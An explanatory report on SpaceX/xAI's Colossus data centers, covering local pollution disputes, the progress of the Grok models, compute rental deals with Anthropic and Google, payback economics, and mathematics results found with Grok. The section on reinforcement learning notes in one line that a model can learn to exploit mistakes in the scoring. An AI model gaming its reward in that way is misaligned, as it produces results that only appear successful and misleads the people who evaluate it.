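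Taylor Logsdon, who bought a house there for $79,000 about 11 years ago, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, their mortgage costs about $500 a month, and she doesn't think they could afford to move. Another resident, Stephanie Norvell, lives less than a mile from the plant. She and her husband have both survived cancer and have heart conditions, and she told the court she worries about gardening or having guests on her deck.

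Residents also object to how little they were told. Officials in Memphis negotiated with xAI for months before announcing Colossus 1, and Southaven's turbines were running before the public had any say. "I want the truth out," Robert Tipton, a local NAACP leader, said in Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*. He wants strict rules and proof that xAI follows them.

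The company says it asked the regulator first and did what the regulator allowed. That fairly answers the charge that it hid its plans from the state, but because of the October ruling, it is not a complete defense in court. Mississippi has sided with the company, arguing that the lawsuit threatens the state's power to regulate the environment, as Hardiman reported in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*.

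### Jobs, taxes, water and electricity prices

Governor Tate Reeves wrote that xAI's $20 billion investment in Mississippi would create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising, according to DeSoto County News. He also warned that shutting off the turbines would immediately disrupt the state's economy. Most of the $20 billion pays for chips, so the figure overstates how much reaches local businesses and workers.

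Reeves has a better argument on electricity. When a utility builds power plants and lines for a data center, its other customers may share the cost. Harress reported that in neighboring Louisiana, the utility Entergy had backed away from promises that customers would not pay for the power infrastructure for another huge data center. SpaceX pays for its own turbines in Southaven, so households there avoid that risk, although they are exposed to the exhaust. The advantage will shrink if Colossus 2 switches to the grid.

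xAI broke ground in Memphis in August 2025 on an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous collection of records about the dispute. Recycled water would be useful at Colossus 1, which switched that autumn to cooling towers that release heat by evaporating water.

The Memphis City Council also voted that August to reserve 25% of the tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to its facilities. This could help neighborhoods such as Boxtown, a historically Black community near Colossus 1. Colonial Hills is closer to the largest group of turbines, but it is in Mississippi, outside the city that collects the tax.

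## What happened to the Grok models

Grok 5, the model xAI was training when it announced the Series E, was still unreleased in early December 2026. SpaceX had released four smaller upgrades since April. In August, one of them scored within two points of the top model in a leading independent ranking, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since widened their lead.

### How more computing power improves a model

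In pretraining, a developer can use extra computing power to train a larger model, to train on more text, or both. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text the model reads. Doubling both the model's size and the amount of text therefore takes four times the computing. The extra computing makes the model better at predicting text, and researchers can forecast the improvement fairly well from smaller runs, using patterns they call scaling laws. The gains shrink as models grow, and better text prediction does not guarantee an equal improvement at a particular job, such as fixing software.

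The number of parameters is also only a rough guide to how much computing a model needs. In many large models, each token passes through a fraction of the parameters, and the rule of thumb applies to that fraction, so an announced total of six trillion parameters is not enough to work out the computing required.

Reinforcement learning uses the machines differently, because much of the computing goes into generating the model's many attempts at problems. A program checks the answers, such as solutions to math questions or code that has to pass tests, and training reinforces the successful attempts. Each attempt can take hours when the task is long. The method works best where success is easy to check, and a model can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring.

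xAI was the first in the industry to use "pretraining-scale compute" for this stage of Grok 4, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025). If the stages used equal amounts of compute, Epoch AI's estimate of the model's total implies that each would have taken about two weeks on 100,000 H100s at peak speed.

Grok 4 was a strong model for its time. It scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, while the runner-up scored 26.9%. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported that the model also ranked first on the Intelligence Index, a score that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis calculates from several tests. Grok 4 scored 100% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high school students. TBPN Digest took this as a sign that the answers had leaked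 into the training data, but a perfect score could also mean that the competition had become too easy for the best models.

### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.8

| Model | Release | Parameters | Intelligence Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | April 30, 2026 | – | 38 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | 1.5 trillion | 54 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | 1.5 trillion | 61 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21, 2026 | 2.1 trillion | – |
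| Grok 4.8 | In testing | – | – |
| Grok 5 | Unreleased | 6 trillion, as announced in 2025 | – |

Grok 4.3 was much better than its predecessor, Grok 4.20. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a gain of 321 Elo points on GDPval-AA, which compares models' work on professional tasks. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 86% of comparisons. Grok 4.3 was still well behind the leading models.

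Grok 4.5 closed most of the gap ten weeks later. In IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), Musk said it was based on V9, a new 1.5-trillion-parameter model, and trained further with data from the AI coding company Cursor. V9 was three times the size of the model then answering Grok users on X. Musk called Grok 4.5 "Opus-class" but faster and cheaper, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) ranked it behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though on a separate index of coding agents it matched GPT-5.5 at much lower cost.

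Musk had also promised in June that SpaceX would release a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. SpaceX came close to that pace for one summer. Grok 4.6 followed Grok 4.5 after 35 days and Grok 4.7 came 40 days later, but SpaceX released no successor in October or November.

Grok 4.6 was probably not trained from scratch either. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that it had the same 1.5 trillion parameters as Grok 4.5, and that Musk expected its gains to come from reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers (*马斯克：Grok 4.6将于8月7日发布，几周后推出2.1万亿参数Grok 4.7*, 2026).

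Grok 4.7 had a new, larger base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) described a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks, many of which take hours. The model got better at checking its own work, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long computer tasks, rose from 20.3% to 38.0%.

Grok 4.8 entered reinforcement learning in November. Musk called it a major departure from Grok 4.7 but said he was not impressed with its current state, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Several versions were still in testing in early December.

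### Grok 5 and its release dates

Musk gave the first detailed description of Grok 5 in November 2025, at the annual conference of Baron Capital, which xAI later named as a Series E investor. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported that he said it would be "the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin". He said it would have six trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, and would handle text, images, video and audio. He also gave it about a 10% chance of achieving artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work.

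xAI planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI publication 新智元. CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models, later gave the target as the end of 2026. On November 10, Musk moved the target again, to perhaps two or three months away, which points to January or February 2027, at least nine months after the original deadline.

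In April, Musk said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with six trillion parameters and another with ten trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5, and SpaceX has not officially announced the model's size. It is therefore unclear whether the model "in training" in January is the one SpaceX will release.

A model with six trillion parameters would take about eight times as much pretraining compute as Grok 4.7, which has 2.1 trillion, and a model with ten trillion would take about 23 times as much. These estimates assume that SpaceX increases the amount of training text in proportion to the model's size and that each token uses the same share of the parameters.

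Musk also plans to train Grok 5 on 25 years of SpaceX data, hoping to make it the world's best AI engineer. Competitors cannot simply buy this data. It should help most with rockets, satellites and similar engineering, and much less with law or medicine.

### Comparison with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Grok came closest to the lead in August. Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 the same score as OpenAI's best model and put it just behind two from Anthropic. In October it introduced a harder version of the index, so the scores in the two rows below are comparable only within each row:

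| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2026 | Opus 5: 63 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 | – | Grok 4.6: 61 |
| October 27, 2026 | Opus 5.5: 58 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | Gemini 4 Argon: 50 | Grok 4.7: 50 or less |

In Artificial Analysis's October ranking, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Grok 4.7, which had been out for five weeks, therefore scored at most 50, at least eight points behind the leader. SpaceX had also lost its lead over Google. In the September ranking, it had been the fourth-best developer, behind Meta, while Google was seventh.

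Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, reached a similar result in August. It found Grok 4.6 better than GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly worse than Opus 5 and Fable 5, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. Cognition competes with Cursor, so it had little reason to favor Grok. Because the two evaluations agree, Grok 4.6's August ranking is unlikely to have been a quirk of one index.

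Musk replied to Cognition by predicting that Grok 4.7 would surpass existing models, but it did not. Even in SpaceX's main comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored higher on four of the seven benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 57.9%. Grok 4.7 did better on electrical engineering, legal work and one of the two software tests. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five of the seven, but the comparison left out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released.

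Price is Grok's clearest advantage. SpaceX charges $6 for a million tokens of output from Grok 4.7, while Fable 5.1 costs $50. The cost of a task also depends on how many steps the model takes. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.6 needed about 53 turns per task and Opus 5 about 103. Opus 5 produced better work, so the choice depends on how much a customer will pay for the difference.

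### Scientific reasoning and GPQA Diamond

In its prospectus, SpaceX cited the benchmark GPQA Diamond as evidence that Grok had reached the frontier in scientific reasoning. The test has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. On the larger set that the Diamond questions come from, experts in the relevant field got about 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% with full use of the web.

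A high score on GPQA Diamond therefore shows real knowledge and an ability to reason through difficult problems, but it no longer shows which leading model is better. Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from the Intelligence Index in September 2026 because the best models score too close to the maximum. The benchmark also has few questions. A model that gets 90% right has a margin of error of about four percentage points in either direction, so a two-point difference between models may be chance.

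The prospectus claim may be true, but it is little help in judging how Grok compares with rival models. When SpaceX published it, the newest public Grok model was Grok 4.3, which scored 38 on the broader index. By early July, three models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored more than 16 points higher.

Doing research also differs from answering exam questions because a scientist has to choose a problem, run an analysis and notice when it has gone wrong. The October version of the index tests some of this with 70 scientific research tasks that a model carries out on a computer and 40 difficult questions from the CritPt benchmark. Grok's results on these would be much better evidence of its research ability than its GPQA Diamond score. SpaceX's main table for Grok 4.7 includes electrical engineering and clinical reasoning, but no test of research in physics, chemistry or biology.

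### Users, subscribers and the Pentagon

SpaceX reported in its prospectus that 117 million people used Grok's AI features in March 2026. That is about a fifth of the 600 million monthly users xAI had advertised in January for X and the Grok apps combined.

Use of the separate Grok app then fell. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model* reported that average daily users had dropped 28% since April, citing the analytics firm Apptopia. The app's market share fell from 10.6% in May to 8.7% in June. These figures leave out people who use Grok inside X, and they predate Grok 4.5, so they don't show whether the better models brought users back.

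Paid subscriptions bring in more per person. When xAI launched Grok 4, it charged $30 a month for the regular version and $300 for SuperGrok Heavy, which uses several AI agents on the same problem. A million regular subscribers would bring in $360 million a year, enough to cover about two days of the AI segment's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. Consumer subscriptions would need to grow enormously to pay for the data centers, which helps explain why SpaceX designed Grok 4.5 mainly for coding and office work.

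Another customer, the US Defense Department, gave xAI a contract in July 2025 worth up to $200 million for work on military uses of AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling, so the award is not evidence that the Pentagon preferred Grok. The full amount would equal less than 3% of the AI segment's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The contract has mattered more in court, where the Justice Department cited the military's reliance on Grok to defend the Southaven turbines.

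### Whether computing power held Grok back

There is some evidence that it did. Grok 4 reached first place after xAI greatly increased the computing it used for reinforcement learning, and Grok 4.7 improved after SpaceX enlarged the base model and trained it for longer. In April, the seven models in training at Colossus 2 had to share 556,000 H100-equivalents. An even split would have given each model about 79,000, fewer than the first cluster at Colossus 1 had in 2024.

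But the company chose that split. By mid-June, Colossus 2 had enough computing power to repeat all of Grok 4's training in less than three days at peak speed. A real run would take longer, but SpaceX had the capacity to train a much better model than Grok 4.3, which was still its newest public model.

Grok 4.5 did not need most of the complex either. SpaceX trained it on "tens of thousands" of GB300s, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*. That was less than half of the 220,000 GPUs Colossus 2 had in operation by April. Grok 4.5 also had half as many parameters as Grok 4.

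Better data probably explains part of the improvement. Cursor's users work on real software, and records of that work can teach a model which changes succeed. The headline of Peers's briefing, *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, gave Cursor some of the credit. SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for the company, three times the size of the Series E. It was buying a product and a staff as well as data, but it would hardly have paid so much if more GPUs could have improved Grok as much. It is hard to separate the effect of the data from that of the larger base model, because Grok 4.5 introduced both at once.

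The change from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 is easier to interpret because the model stayed the same size. It gained five points on the index in five weeks, which shows how much SpaceX could gain without a larger model. Computing power may still have contributed, since reinforcement learning also uses GPUs.

The effect of staff departures is harder to assess. By mid-February 2026, six of the eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left. Losing that many senior people could easily delay a project as complicated as Grok 5, and it may have slowed xAI early in the year. But Grok improved fastest in the months after they left, when SpaceX was working with Cursor's staff and had moved engineers from Starlink and its Starship rocket program to AI software, and xAI still caught up in August.

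Musk has blamed software for part of the more recent delay. SpaceX replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used software packages for training and running models, with its own code in C and C++. That took six to eight months, according to 新智元. The team also extensively revised the examples it used to fine-tune Grok 4.8, another job that more chips would not have done.

The software affects how much computing power SpaceX gets from its chips. If GPUs spend 30% of their time on useful work and better code raises this to 45%, the effect is the same as buying 50% more GPUs. The rewrite could therefore benefit later models even though it delayed Grok 4.8.

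Other developers have also done well without a site as large as Colossus 2. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored just below Grok 4.6 in August. 新智元 pointed to GLM-5.4, another Chinese model, which passes data through some of its layers repeatedly. It has 750 billion parameters but reportedly performs like models with two to three trillion.

Through the summer of 2026, data and training methods probably limited Grok more than a shortage of chips did. Chips could become the main limit for Grok 5, because a model with six or ten trillion parameters needs far more computing power than anything SpaceX has released. SpaceX would be partly responsible for any shortage, since it was renting capacity to Anthropic. Musk had just conceded that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was better than Grok 4.8.

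## Who uses the computing power

In January 2026, xAI listed its data centers among its main achievements and was training Grok 5 on its own machines. A few months later, SpaceX still called the combination of its computing infrastructure, Grok and live data from X "a formidable competitive advantage" in its prospectus. By then, SpaceX had agreed to let Anthropic, whose models score higher than Grok, use all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Google and the startup Reflection AI signed contracts in June.

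All three pay under cloud services agreements, which give a customer the use of SpaceX's chips for a monthly fee. In August, SpaceX announced further contracts without naming the customers:

| Customer | Monthly fee | Period | GPUs | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | May 2026 to May 2029 | About 325,000 | Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | At least 110,000 | Probably Colossus 2 |
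| Reflection AI | $150 million | July 2026 to some time in 2029 | Undisclosed number of GB300s | Colossus 2 |
| Unnamed | About $1.1 billion on average | Six months from October 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Anthropic needed more computing power immediately, but a large data center can take years to build. Tom's Hardware presented Colossus 1 as a ready-made solution. The first agreement covered at least 300 megawatts there. It later grew to include Colossus 2, according to Verdict, which cited a post by Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, put the total at roughly 325,000 GPUs. Colossus 1 has about 230,000, which leaves some 95,000 at Colossus 2. Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while its capacity was growing. Either company can end the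 contract on 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus as quoted by Willison (2026).

Google would pay SpaceX about $30 billion in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google could cancel, or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee, if SpaceX did not deliver them by September 30, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month*. Google probably did not cancel, since Gerut still listed it as a customer in late October. After December 31, 2026, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

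Google pays about $8,400 a month for each GPU, and Anthropic pays about $3,800. Most of Anthropic's chips are older, which explains much of the difference. If Anthropic paid Google's rate for its 95,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, the rest of its fee would come to about $2,000 a month for each GPU at Colossus 1. Prices may also have risen between the two deals. Chief Financial Officer Bret Johnsen told analysts in August that the terms were getting better with each agreement.

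Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, develops open-source models, which other people can download and run themselves. It was still training them when it signed its contract with SpaceX, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Reports differ on when the contract ends. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (Curry, 2026) gives May 2029, but the 35 monthly payments of $150 million due by then would total $5.25 billion. Reaching $6.3 billion, the total that IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* also reported, would take 42 payments, which would run until December 2029. At Google's price, $150 million a month would rent about 18,000 GPUs.

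Clubic's *SpaceX : l'IA « Colossus » au cœur d'un data center géant* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested about €725 million in Reflection the year before. Some of Nvidia's money may therefore reach SpaceX as rent from Reflection and return to Nvidia when SpaceX buys more chips, much as it did when Nvidia invested in xAI.

Over their full terms, the three named contracts are worth about $81 billion, but SiliconANGLE reported only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the agreements SpaceX signed that quarter. The cancellation clauses probably explain the gap. Reflection can cancel on 90 days' notice after its first three months, according to Asianet Newsable. If all three customers canceled as early as their contracts allow, they would owe SpaceX roughly $10 billion for the period after June 30, much closer to the $14.1 billion reported.

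### From partner to subsidiary: Cursor

Cursor began as an outside partner that used SpaceX's machines and supplied data for training Grok. SpaceX agreed in the second quarter to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere. In August, Epoch AI listed Cursor as one of three users of Colossus 2, along with Anthropic and SpaceX's own AI business.

On the August earnings call, Musk said the purchase had cleared almost all its regulatory hurdles, but he would not discuss joint products until it closed. It had evidently closed by the end of September, because Gerut's report listed the acquisition as one reason for the growth in third-quarter AI revenue.

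Before the purchase, Cursor, like Anthropic, was an outside company using capacity that Grok could have had. Now SpaceX keeps whatever Cursor earns, and the chips Cursor uses support SpaceX's own coding business, but they are still not necessarily available for training Grok.

### Colossus 1's technical problems

SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 partly because its own engineers had trouble using it, according to *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), a Bloomberg report that relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses working as one cluster. But connecting Colossus 1 to the other two, which are more than 10 miles away, caused delays, and the site's aging network made the problem worse. SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

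Ten miles between sites delays a signal by only about a tenth of a millisecond, which no chatbot user would notice. But a training run spread across sites has to send a lot of data between them at every step, so old or low-bandwidth links can slow the whole cluster even over a short distance.

Colossus 1 also mixes H100s and H200s with newer GB200s and, by Ludlow's account, some older processors, while the other sites use Nvidia's Blackwell generation more uniformly. If an H100 and a GB200 receive equal amounts of work, the GB200 finishes in about two-fifths of the time and then waits for the H100. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but balancing the load across hundreds of thousands of chips is hard. Inference largely avoids both problems, because a small group of identical chips can answer each request on its own. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic was using the site for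 inference.

*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in concluding that SpaceX had no surplus capacity and could not make Colossus 1 work for Grok. Ludlow wrote that SpaceX was not fully using the site, so it did have capacity to spare. xAI released Grok 4 before Colossus 2 started up, so it had trained a leading model without the newer site. About 87% of the GPUs at Colossus 1 are H100s and H200s, which have the same peak speed.

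The problems at Colossus 1 also can't explain why SpaceX rents out newer machines. Saleem pointed out in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs* that Reflection gets GB300s at Colossus 2, and saw this as a reason to doubt Grok's future. Johnsen has said that SpaceX is not giving up on Grok. Musk has said that SpaceX could end Anthropic's contract early if computing power became very scarce, because "we might need it back at some point".

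### How much is left for Grok

SpaceX does not publish how it divides its machines, but the contracts and chip counts allow an estimate. At the end of September 2026, it had about 230,000 GPUs running at Colossus 1 and 550,000 at Colossus 2. The table assumes that Google had received all 110,000 of its GPUs by then and that they were Blackwell chips, since Anthropic has all of Colossus 1:

| User | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
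|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 325,000 | 516,000 |
| Google | 110,000 | 278,000 |
| Reflection AI | About 18,000 | 45,000 |
| Left for SpaceX | About 327,000 | 827,000 |
| Total | 780,000 | 1,666,000 |

SpaceX kept about 42% of the GPUs but half of the computing power, because all the chips it kept were new. Grok uses at most that half, since Cursor and X also use some of it and some chips may be idle.

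The estimate is less certain from October onward because of the contracts with unnamed customers. If those customers pay the same price per GPU as Google, their contracts would cover about 134,000 GPUs and cut SpaceX's share to 29%, assuming SpaceX added no machines. But SpaceX was about to start up another 220,000 GB300s, which would bring its share back to 47%. If the unnamed customers pay more per GPU for a short contract, they are using fewer chips and SpaceX has more left.

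Training Grok uses only part of the remaining computing power. When an analyst asked how SpaceX would divide the capacity it plans to add in 2027, Musk guessed that "maybe 10%" of its computing would go to training Grok. He expected that share to fall over time, with far more going to inference and to customers. But 10% of the September total would still be about 167,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 100,000 H100s that Epoch AI associates with Grok 4. If SpaceX reaches 10 gigawatts, 10% would be one gigawatt, more than the roughly 830 megawatts that Epoch AI estimated for all the GPU servers at Colossus 2 in June 2026.

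### Revenue from the contracts

The agreements produced $1.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, although the first had started only in May. That was more than 60% of the AI segment's $2.56 billion and about 90% of the segment's revenue growth since the first quarter. Nearly all of the $1.6 billion came from Anthropic. The Next Web reported that "Customer B", which it took to be Anthropic, accounted for about $1.5 billion, or 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue.

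AI revenue then almost tripled to $7.56 billion in the third quarter. Full payments from Anthropic and Reflection would account for $4.2 billion, or 56%. Revenue from everything except the new agreements had been just under $1 billion in the second quarter. Subtracting both amounts leaves $2.4 billion, which must have come from Google's early payments, Cursor, and growth at Grok and X, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

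From October, the three named contracts and the unnamed ones should bring in about $3.4 billion a month, or $10.3 billion a quarter. The monthly amount is around 40% of what SpaceX needs in December to reach its target of $100 billion in annualized revenue. Even with Starlink growing quickly, much of the rest has to come from Cursor, Grok or computing contracts that SpaceX has not yet described.

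### Whether the data centers pay for themselves in a month

Morningstar published a claim by the research firm PitchBook that SpaceX could recover its spending in under a month. The claim is based on the $2.7 million per megawatt that SpaceX gave for "data center construction costs" in a confidential draft of the prospectus from March 2026. PitchBook added that SpaceX would need 2.2 months if the cost were double. That implies 1.1 months at the original cost, so PitchBook's figures don't quite support the claim of under a month.

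The larger problem is that the comparison leaves out the cost of chips. Even the industry benchmark that SpaceX used, $12.3 million per megawatt, is only about a third of Epoch AI's figure for a data center with chips. PitchBook also compared Anthropic's whole fee with the cost of two clusters at Colossus 2, although most of the GPUs Anthropic rents are at Colossus 1.

A better calculation compares each fee with the full cost of the machines that earn it. Epoch AI's estimates come to $12.9 billion for Colossus 1 and about $81,000 for each GPU at Colossus 2, including its share of the buildings and power equipment:

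| What SpaceX has to recover | Cost | Monthly fee | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the first two Colossus 2 clusters, without chips | $1.2 billion | $1.25 billion (Anthropic) | Just under 1 month |
| The same clusters with chips | $18.6 billion | $1.25 billion (Anthropic) | 15 months |
| All the machines Anthropic rents | $20.6 billion | $1.25 billion (Anthropic) | 16 to 17 months |
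| The 110,000 GPUs Google rents | $9.0 billion | $920 million (Google) | 10 months |

These payback times leave out electricity, staff and repairs. SpaceX may also have paid less than Epoch AI's standard estimate. If it paid $30 million per megawatt instead of $38 million, it would recover the cost of the machines Anthropic uses in 13 months and the cost of those Google uses in about 8.

Johnsen himself made a more modest claim on the August call, when he told analysts that new spending on computing was paying for itself in less than a year. SpaceX cited another $6.7 billion of contracts as an example. Google's contract makes this plausible. At Epoch AI's cost estimate, SpaceX would recover its money within a year as long as running costs took less than about a fifth of the fee. Anthropic's contract wouldn't pay back that quickly, but it mostly covers machines SpaceX already had.

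Customers also have to stay long enough to pay for the machines. Google can give notice at the start of 2027 and leave around the end of March, after paying about $5.5 billion, or three-fifths of the cost of the machines it uses. Cape Fear Advisors argued that SpaceX was buying long-lasting equipment to serve customers who could soon leave. Anthropic is also arranging computing power from other suppliers. In July it announced a deal with the chipmaker AMD for up to two gigawatts, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027.

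If a customer left, SpaceX could rent the chips to someone else or use them for Grok. Musk expects buyers to keep competing for them because he estimates that demand for AI hardware is growing by 200% a year, while production of memory chips, the current bottleneck, is growing by about 20%. The cancellation clauses would matter most if that shortage ended and many customers left at once.

### A departure from the January plan, or a way to pay for it

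The case that SpaceX abandoned the plan starts in January, when xAI presented Colossus to investors as the foundation for Grok and its other products and did not mention renting machines to other AI developers. Five months later, SpaceX was renting machines, including some of its newest, to Grok's competitors. Morningstar argued that if Grok were SpaceX's real advantage, Anthropic "would be the last company renting the servers". Each GPU that Anthropic uses to serve its customers is unavailable to Grok and helps a rival earn money for better models.

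The March draft suggests that renting out computing power on this scale was a late change of plan. SpaceX told regulators then that it expected to invest for several years before the AI segment had lasting positive earnings, even before depreciation and similar charges. On that measure, the segment earned $1.15 billion in the next quarter, largely because of the new contracts. If SpaceX had already planned to rent out so much of its capacity, it would probably have expected to earn money sooner.

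The opposing argument is that renting out computing power made the plan affordable. xAI promised to build infrastructure faster but did not promise to reserve all of it for Grok. 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026) reports that SpaceX expected capital expenditure of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026. The $10.3 billion from the contracts would cover more than a quarter of that, before deducting running costs. Without it, SpaceX would have to raise more money from investors and lenders or build more slowly, while chips that Grok's developers were not using lost value.

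Renting out computing power has not left Grok with less than it had in January. Epoch AI estimates that xAI then had about 554,000 H100-equivalents running across the two sites. By the end of September, SpaceX had rented out half of a much larger total and kept about 827,000 for itself. That is almost 50% more than xAI had in January, although Cursor uses part of it.

The financing argument is therefore stronger for 2026. SpaceX did change its plan, but Grok's developers still had more machines than before, and earlier Grok models had not used all the computing power available. That could change with Grok 5 and its successors, which need far more. If SpaceX then keeps renting out machines that its own developers need, it will be giving up some of Grok's chances of success for the rental income. The 90-day clause in Anthropic's contract lets SpaceX stop renting them out.

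## How the spending relates to "Understanding the Universe"

xAI's mission is older than its data centers and its chatbot. In April 2023, Musk said he would launch "TruthGPT", a truth-seeking AI that would try to understand the nature of the universe, as Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI* recalled. He announced xAI on July 12. Its goal was to "understand the true nature of the universe", according to Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*.

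From the start, Musk also wanted the company to compete with OpenAI and sell to consumers and businesses, as The Decoder (2023) reported. But some members of the founding team had worked on AI for science. They had contributed to Minerva, a Google model for mathematical and scientific problems, and to autoformalization, which translates ordinary mathematics into a language that a computer can check.

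xAI repeated the mission in its January 2026 announcement, but the achievements it listed there were mostly data centers and commercial products, and none was a scientific discovery.

By June, the mission had become one of three in SpaceX's prospectus, which aimed to make life multiplanetary, "to understand the true nature of the universe", and to spread consciousness to the stars. Rockets can therefore now serve the company's mission, as AI models can. SpaceX also used the mission to argue for data centers in orbit. It doubts that power supplies on Earth can keep up with AI, so it expects to start deploying the orbital data centers as early as 2028. The Federal Communications Commission has since authorized a million satellites for the purpose, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*.

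### The argument for the spending

Taken together, SpaceX's statements in the prospectus imply that more computing power produces more capable models, and that a capable model that seeks the truth will advance scientific discovery. Revenue from subscriptions, business software and advertising would then fund more computing power, and the cycle would repeat. If all of these steps are correct, even a GPU that helps someone write office software contributes indirectly to science.

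SpaceX wrote that for complex reasoning, compute is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence". That is broadly right, but Grok's progress in the summer of 2026 probably came more from data and training methods than from additional chips. Chips are more strongly linked to revenue, because other AI companies now pay SpaceX billions of dollars a quarter for computing capacity.

The mission depends most on whether the models lead to discoveries. A company can build bigger data centers, train better models and earn more money for years without discovering anything new about the universe.

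### Discoveries made with Grok

The best-documented results are in mathematics. *Grokability in five inequalities* (May 2026) describes five findings that Ivanisvili and Xie, both at the University of California, Irvine, reached in conversation with Grok and then checked themselves.

One concerns the surface area of convex shapes, which have no dents, in spaces with many dimensions. Mathematicians weight the surface by a bell curve, so parts near the center count for more. The largest possible weighted surface area grows in proportion to the fourth root of the number of dimensions, but nobody knows the exact multiplier. With Grok's help, Ivanisvili and Xie raised the lower limit on the multiplier by about 9%, the first improvement since 2003.

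Another concerns polynomials whose inputs are all +1 or −1. The ratio of a polynomial's root-mean-square size to its average absolute size can grow with its degree, and the problem is to find the smallest number that limits the growth per degree. A mathematician had asked in 2014 whether the square root of 2 was enough. Grok found an argument that the number must be at least the square root of 3.

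| Quantity | Best earlier value | Value found with Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for the weighted surface, lower limit | 0.287 | 0.313 |
| Growth per degree, lower limit | 1.414 | 1.732 |
| Growth per degree, upper limit | 2.69 | 2.408 |
| Autoconvolution constant, lower limit | 1.28 | 1.2802 |
| Size constant for g-Sidon sets, upper limit | 1.25 | 1.2499 |
| Constant in the balanced Szarek inequality | None published | Exact value |

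The autoconvolution constant measures how flat a function can become when combined with itself. It also determines how large a set of whole numbers can be if no sum of two members occurs too often, which is the g-Sidon problem. Those two rows of the table therefore describe the same advance.

Ivanisvili and Xie did not count the result about the square root of 2 as a new mathematical fact, because some experts already knew that this value was too small and the new upper limit followed directly from an earlier paper. They called the autoconvolution improvement "not particularly substantial", but were impressed that Grok had found it from a single prompt, while the previous record had taken about 20,000 hours of processor time.

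The balanced Szarek inequality is a more complete result. It concerns weighted sums of random plus and minus signs when exactly half are plus. For *n* signs, the average absolute value of the sum is at least √((*n* − 2) / (2(*n* − 1))) times its root-mean-square value, and no larger factor works. The factor is about 0.58 for four signs and approaches 0.71 as *n* grows.

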